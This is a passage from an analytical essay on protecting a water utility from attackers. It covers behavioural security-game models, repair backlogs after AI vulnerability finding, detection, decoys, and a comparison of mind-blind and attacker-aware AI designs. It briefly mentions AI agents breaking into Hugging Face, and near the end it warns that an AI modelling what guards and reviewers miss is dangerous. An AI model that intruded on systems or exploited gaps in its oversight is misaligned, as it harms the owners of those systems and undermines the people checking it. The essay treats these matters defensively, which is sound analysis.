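The penalty is a negative number. The score replaces λ times the expected value in the quantal response formula. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters people as much as removing about 2.7 points of reward. The model's forecasts fitted people's choices in 51% of test settings, compared with 8% for the older quantal response model and 44% for a version that also included the defender's rewards and penalties.

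Nguyen and colleagues built a defence on this model, called SU-BRQR, and compared it with MATCH in 22 settings for each group:

| Attackers and game | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

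The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. SU-BRQR's advantage over MATCH was smaller against them, partly because the model had learned from online workers. There were also fewer experts than online workers, who numbered at least 45 per setting, so a difference was harder to detect. The experts chose somewhat better targets, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers, but they were far from perfect. SU-BRQR did better on average than a Stackelberg plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

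These counts leave out the size of each win. With eight targets, against the online workers, SU-BRQR's lead was no more than 0.4 points in 8 of the 22 settings, in a game whose payoffs ran from −10 to 10. For a utility, a frequent small improvement might not justify the cost of studying attackers.

SU-BRQR's advantage also shrank when MATCH could use the same information. Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the new scores and used the behavioural model to choose β. SU-BRQR then did better in 5 settings and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 14. Combining a model of people with a limit on the damage from its errors therefore worked about as well as relying entirely on the model.

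Neither Pita and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested the plain worst-case plan against these methods. Every defence they compared already used the attackers' rewards and penalties, which participants saw on the screen but a real utility would have to guess. The experiments are good evidence about whether to model how attackers make decisions, but they provide little evidence about how much a defender loses by not knowing what attackers want.

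### How much data a model needs

The original weights came from 33 people who played ten games each, or about 330 choices. Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights for the larger game from 388 choices. A water utility might record that many attempts on its billing website within a year, but it will never see hundreds of attempts to poison the water. To estimate weights for its own attackers, it would also need to know what each attacker believed about the defences, which the experimenters controlled.

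A model that predicts attacks more accurately may not produce a better defence. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) found that in data from the 24-target game, the model with the better predictions also gave the better defence in 85% to 91% of comparisons, depending on how they measured accuracy. They then ran a new experiment in which people chose a route through a network to reach a target, as a smuggler might. Using data from 394 participants, they found that more accurate prediction was strongly linked to better defence in only 22% to 24% of comparisons.

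The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Too little data did not seem to be the reason, because most models' errors had levelled off by the time they had 33 examples. Ford and colleagues had trained some models on people's responses to a worst-case plan, which tends to make an attacker's best options equally attractive. In 11 of the 15 networks, that plan left only three distinct combinations of reward and risk, so people's choices revealed little about their preferences. Models trained on responses to a more varied defence were about twice as likely to show the strong link.

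Ignoring attackers' minds has a hidden drawback. A utility that follows the worst-case plan for years may learn little that would help it do better later. It could deliberately vary its defences to learn more, but this would be reckless at the treatment plant, where each experiment would expose customers to more danger.

### Limiting regret

Nguyen (2015), in *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, recommends behavioural models where data are plentiful and robust methods where they are scarce. The robust method Nguyen proposes is *minimax regret*, which is less cautious than planning for the worst case. A plan's regret is how much more the defender loses under it than they would have lost had they known the attacker's values. The defender chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

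In the guard example, suppose the utility knows that it faces either the thief or someone who shares its own values, but has no idea how likely each is. The best possible losses are 1.0 against the thief and 2.86 against the other attacker. Setting *c* at 0.58 makes the regret equal for both:

| Plan | Loss to the thief | Loss to the other attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.86 |
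| Minimax regret | 2.33 | 4.18 | 1.33 |
| Stackelberg, designed for the thief | 1.0 | 7.5 | 4.64 |

This compromise is sensible when the utility could recover from the losses. If a loss of 4.18 meant deaths and a loss of 2.86 did not, avoiding regret would be a poor reason to accept the larger loss. Minimax regret also requires a list or range of possible attacker values, though not their probabilities, so the design again depends on some knowledge of attackers.

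Nguyen also uses regret to decide which of the attacker's values are worth investigating. If the treatment plant would get the same protection however much a thief valued it, the utility doesn't need to estimate that value and can study only the ones that could change where the guard goes.

All the attackers in these experiments were people. An AI agent that calculated its expected gains correctly would behave more like the attacker in the Stackelberg plan, and weights learned from people could predict its choices badly. Its aims might also be harder to guess than a thief's, as they were in the break-in at Hugging Face. But a defender with access to the attacker's model could run the guard game thousands of times and observe its choices, which is impossible with human saboteurs. The results would apply only while real attackers used that model with similar instructions.

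## Comparing the whole design with attacker-aware defence

If the water utility could afford a second night guard, it could cover both the treatment plant and the billing office every night, and would have no reason to study the thief. Knowledge of attackers is useful because defenders can't protect everything, so its value depends on how much they can protect.

### What attacker knowledge is worth

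The four-findings example can show this. One ranking there uses the chance that someone tries each attack, and the other leaves it out. The table gives the expected yearly loss that each ranking removes:

| Repairs the utility can afford | With the chance of an attempt | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |

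Knowledge of the attacker is worth most when the utility can afford two repairs, and nothing when it can afford all four. It can save at most the expected loss from the findings that the mind-blind ranking leaves open, and that loss falls to zero as the utility repairs the remaining findings.

The order of repairs hardly matters if they are fast enough. Suppose the utility will repair all four, at one a month, and attempts are equally likely at any time of year. Its expected loss before it finishes is 2.2 units if it starts with billing and mail, and 4.7 if it starts with treatment control and pumping. At one repair a day, the figures would be 0.07 and 0.15.

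Cheap, fast and safe repairs would therefore remove most of the advantage of an attacker-aware ranking. Some of the advantage would remain, because the utility can't repair a weakness that nobody has found or take away a tanker driver's ability to crash the tanker.

### Whether repairs are keeping up

AI has made it much easier to find flaws. Repairing them takes work from the people who maintain the software and the people who run it.

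Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. As far as the company knew, they had patched 629, or 12% of the total. On 22 May the count had been 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

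Many more findings still need checking. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of Anthropic's candidates, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while its public ledger of individual flaws gained only 15 fixes. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

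The ledger probably records fixes late, since it listed 217 when Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, adds that outsiders can't count the flaws that Anthropic's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, find in their own software and fix quietly. The true number of repairs is therefore higher than either count.

Even a wrong report takes up a maintainer's time. Anthropic now offers projects a scanning service whose reports no person has checked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up, because many others are "already overwhelmed". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow its disclosures, according to an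 article reposted on longform.social. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, blames backlogs of reports for the closure of reporting programmes, including curl's.

Maintainers seem to cope better when the finder does more of the work. The security firm Trail of Bits pairs its engineers with OpenAI's models and sends maintainers proposed fixes as well as reports. Its *Issues found* counts 2,036 reports across 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 (23%), another 213 have a fix awaiting acceptance, and the remaining 1,357 apparently have no fix yet. This takes a lot of skilled labour. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, who proposed 64 code changes in the first week.

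Filtering also helps. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A well-staffed project may not need the filter. Mozilla, for example, asked Anthropic to send its Firefox findings in bulk without validating each one, and fixed most of the 112 findings in a single release.

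AI can write patches too, as OpenAI's system did for 948 Linux flaws. But someone still has to check that each patch stops the attack and breaks nothing else. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study which found that half of AI-written patches don't work. If that rate is typical, automation moves much of the labour from writing patches to checking them. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that drafts a patch for each validated finding but ships nothing until a person approves it.

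A patch protects the utility only after the utility installs it. More than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws they faced in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports data from the security company Qualys, which counted each flaw on each system as one *instance*. Organisations had closed 65% of KEV instances 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, down from 73% a year earlier. They closed more instances than ever, but the total number had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

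Defenders have the most reason to fix those flaws, so they repair ordinary flaws at lower rates. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, an older study, found that a typical organisation could fix only about one in ten of its vulnerabilities. Findings from penetration tests, in which an organisation pays experts to attack its own systems, more closely resemble the searcher's output. Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report Don't Miss the Trees for the Forest* reports that organisations fix only about half of the high-risk findings, and that this share has barely changed over time.

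At these repair rates, most organisations are still in the part of the table where attacker knowledge is valuable. Cyentia Institute also found that organisations that prioritize with exploit intelligence close high-risk flaws nearly twice as fast as others. Abbasi describes a minority that use information about attackers to patch flaws before CISA lists them. Organisations patched 63.7 million instances early in 2025, 30% more than in 2024 but a smaller share of the total (12.1%, down from 16.6%). Organisations that buy such intelligence probably also have larger security teams, so the intelligence may not fully explain their results.

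### When repairs do harm

Speeding up repairs also has a drawback. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and elsewhere. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

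However, the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the National Security Agency's outage on patching. Organisations had received an alert in October to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in the programming language PHP, and some systems did not restart properly afterwards. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix, and said that AI did not cause its outage. These cases show that patches can cause serious outages, but not how often they do.

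The risk of harm gives attacker knowledge another use. Suppose a hurried patch has a 5% chance of stopping a system for several hours, and a month of testing would remove that risk. The utility's managers rate such a stoppage at 20 for treatment control and 4 for billing:

| System | Expected cost of rushing | Expected cost of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment control | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.04 |
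| Billing | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 10.8 ÷ 12 = 0.9 |

The utility should rush the billing patch and test the treatment-control patch first. If it assumed that someone would certainly try each attack once a year, it would put the expected loss from waiting at 4.2 for treatment control and rush that patch too. So even a utility with unlimited staff and free patches would benefit from knowing how likely an attack is, if patches can break things.

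### Attackers who can afford to try everything

AI can also build attacks cheaply, as OpenAI's Linux exploits and Shaikh's tests on web software showed. Google reports that criminals use AI to reverse-engineer patches, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. A patch shows what the software's makers changed, so publishing one can lead attackers to the flaw, which remains on unpatched machines. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

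Defenders have less and less time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In the newest measurement, from the security company Cogent's *The 2026 Verizon DBIR shows vulnerability management has become a remediation problem*, time to exploitation fell from 125 days in January 2025 to 10 hours in April 2026. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives an average of minus seven days, which means that attacks typically began before a patch existed. Qualys also tracked 52 prominent flaws. Attackers had weaponised half of the 52 before public disclosure, and for 88% of the 52, defenders took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it.

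Both companies sell products that promise faster repairs, and figures for time to exploitation leave out flaws that nobody exploited. Qualys says that fewer than 1% of disclosed flaws are a confirmed, weaponised and remotely exploitable risk. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Attackers are not yet trying to exploit every flaw, though the low count may partly reflect successful defence, since maintainers could have patched some flaws before attackers knew about them.

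If they did, the mind-blind ranking would improve, because it already treats attackers as equally likely to try every route.

Cheap exploits don't make every target profitable. A thief can't sell access to a chlorine pump as easily as a list of bank details. As exploits get cheaper, attacks should therefore even out across the flaws within the billing system before they even out between the billing and treatment systems. Knowing which assets attackers want would then keep much of its value, even as records of which flaws they use became less informative.

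Shorter warning times, by contrast, make a good ranking more valuable. If attacks begin within ten hours, defenders can complete fewer repairs in time, so each badly chosen repair wastes a larger share of their effort. The delay before a flaw enters KEV also matters more. The utility needs to decide in advance which kinds of finding it would rush. When an attack begins before any patch exists, the utility has to detect the intruder instead.

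### Catching an intruder

A computer can detect intruders from a system's behaviour alone. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to its operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as suspicious. The method detected several common attacks on mail and printing programs without any description of the attacker. The utility could similarly raise an alarm whenever the chlorine controller receives a command from a machine outside the control room, a rule that passes the change-of-attacker test.

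False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the utility's computers record a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags one normal event in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only 1% of its alarms are real. For half its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most one normal event in 100,000. Stefan Axelsson reached a similar figure in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

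Signatures of known attacks cause fewer false alarms, but they are a form of attack record and miss new methods. Staff can also use asset values to cope with false alarms, by investigating alarms from treatment control before those from staff mail.

Logins with stolen passwords are harder to detect because they are valid. The detector might need data showing that a particular engineer never logs in at 3 a.m. A table of login times describes someone's habits without representing their beliefs or aims, so it would probably be acceptable as a limited model under Arbital's rule.

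*Threat hunting* means searching for intruders who haven't set off an alarm. Hunters often start from the known methods of a particular group. They could instead start from the routes to treatment control that the searcher has found, and check the logs for the traces an attacker would leave on each one. They wouldn't need to model the attacker's motives to do this, and Shaikh's system already writes detection rules for the attacks it carries out. But a utility with 1,000 findings can't hunt along every route at once, so it would have to choose which to check first, as it does with repairs. No published study seems to compare the two ways of hunting.

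### Decoys

A *decoy* is a fake machine, file or account that nobody has an honest reason to use. Almost any contact with one is suspicious, so decoys raise few false alarms. A mind-blind program could place them along the routes it has found to valuable assets.

Such decoys work best against attackers who try everything. Suppose five of the 50 machines on the utility's network are decoys. An intruder who tries ten machines at random has a 69% chance of touching at least one decoy, compared with 28% for an intruder who tries three. If AI makes attackers less selective, it also makes them easier to catch with decoys.

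A careful attacker tries to tell real machines from fake ones, so the defender also has to think about what the attacker believes. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional security testers attack a network. They varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the testers about deception. Using decoys and telling the testers about them had the largest effect on the attack. A utility could do the same by announcing that it uses decoys, without predicting what any individual attacker would think. Making a decoy tempting requires knowing more about the attacker, since a fake customer database would attract a thief but probably not a saboteur.

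### Attribution and deterrence

*Attribution* means working out who carried out an attack. Software can group attacks that share code or servers without considering anyone's aims, but identifying who is behind those attacks and predicting what they will do next requires a model of the attacker. The utility can often restore its systems without knowing who attacked it, but it needs attribution to judge whether the intruder is likely to return, and police need it to make an arrest.

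AI attackers might be easier to understand than human ones if investigators can read their reasoning. METR inferred the aims of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it had access to records that a victim would not normally have.

Deterrence depends on what attackers expect to happen to them. A mind-blind defence can discourage attacks by making them fail, but it can't judge which threat of punishment would work. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, measured the effects of police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee. A coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks, whereas highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. That difference would have been hard to predict from the technical details of the attacks.

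Governments handle most deterrence, so a water utility loses little by leaving it out of its own design, but a national agency would lose much more.

### Three ways to divide the work

The proposed design could be mind-blind throughout, or people could add attacker knowledge to the results of a mind-blind search. The main alternative is a single AI that both searches for weaknesses and models attackers.

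| Function | Fully mind-blind | Mind-blind search, with people adding attacker knowledge | Fully attacker-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code and equipment | Strong where a machine can check the result | The same | The same, with clues about where attackers are looking |
| Finding attacks through people | Shows who could cause harm | People also judge which stories would be believable | Predicts who would fall for which story |
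| Ranking repairs | Uses the loss and the chance that the attack works | People add the chance of an attempt | Estimates the chance of an attempt itself |
| Placing guards | Worst-case plan | People decide how far to depart from the worst-case plan | Predicts how attackers will respond |
| Detecting intruders | Looks for abnormal behaviour | People add signatures and warnings | Also predicts the intruder's next step |
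| Hunting | Checks the traces of each route | People choose which routes to check first | Chooses the routes itself |
| Decoys | Places them along routes | People make them tempting | Adapts them to each intruder |
| Attribution | Groups attacks by shared tools | Investigators infer identity and aims | Infers identity and aims itself |
| Deterrence | Makes attacks fail | Managers and police decide on threats | Predicts which threats would work |
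| Main bottleneck | Capacity to repair and to check alarms | Hours of human judgement | Checking the AI, and data on rare attacks |

The fully mind-blind arrangement works well only if the utility can repair nearly everything. If there are 1,000 findings and the utility can repair one in ten, it would leave 900 open without considering which ones anyone is likely to attack. The arrangement suits a small, isolated system such as the chlorine controls much better, because the utility may be able to deal with every finding there.

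A fully attacker-aware AI saves the most labour and can react within minutes, which matters more as attackers exploit weaknesses faster. But it combines a list of ways into the plant with a model of what the guards and reviewers will miss, and this combination is the danger described in the safety case. Its forecasts of rare attacks, such as poisoning, would also be very hard to check.

The combined arrangement needs people who understand attackers and have time to apply that knowledge. If the search returned 1,000 findings a month and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours, more than one person's full-time job. But the chance of an attempt depends largely on the asset and on the access an attacker needs. With five assets and four levels of access, the analyst could spend half an hour judging that chance for each of the 20 groups of findings, then 15 minutes on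 each of the 30 top-ranked findings, for a total of 17.5 hours a month.

The saving depends on how similar the findings in each group are. The calculation also leaves out the hours needed to confirm findings and test patches, which all three arrangements require. If attacks can begin ten hours after disclosure, a monthly meeting is too slow for the most urgent findings. The analyst would have to decide beforehand which groups justify an immediate patch, and someone would have to be on call at night to install it.
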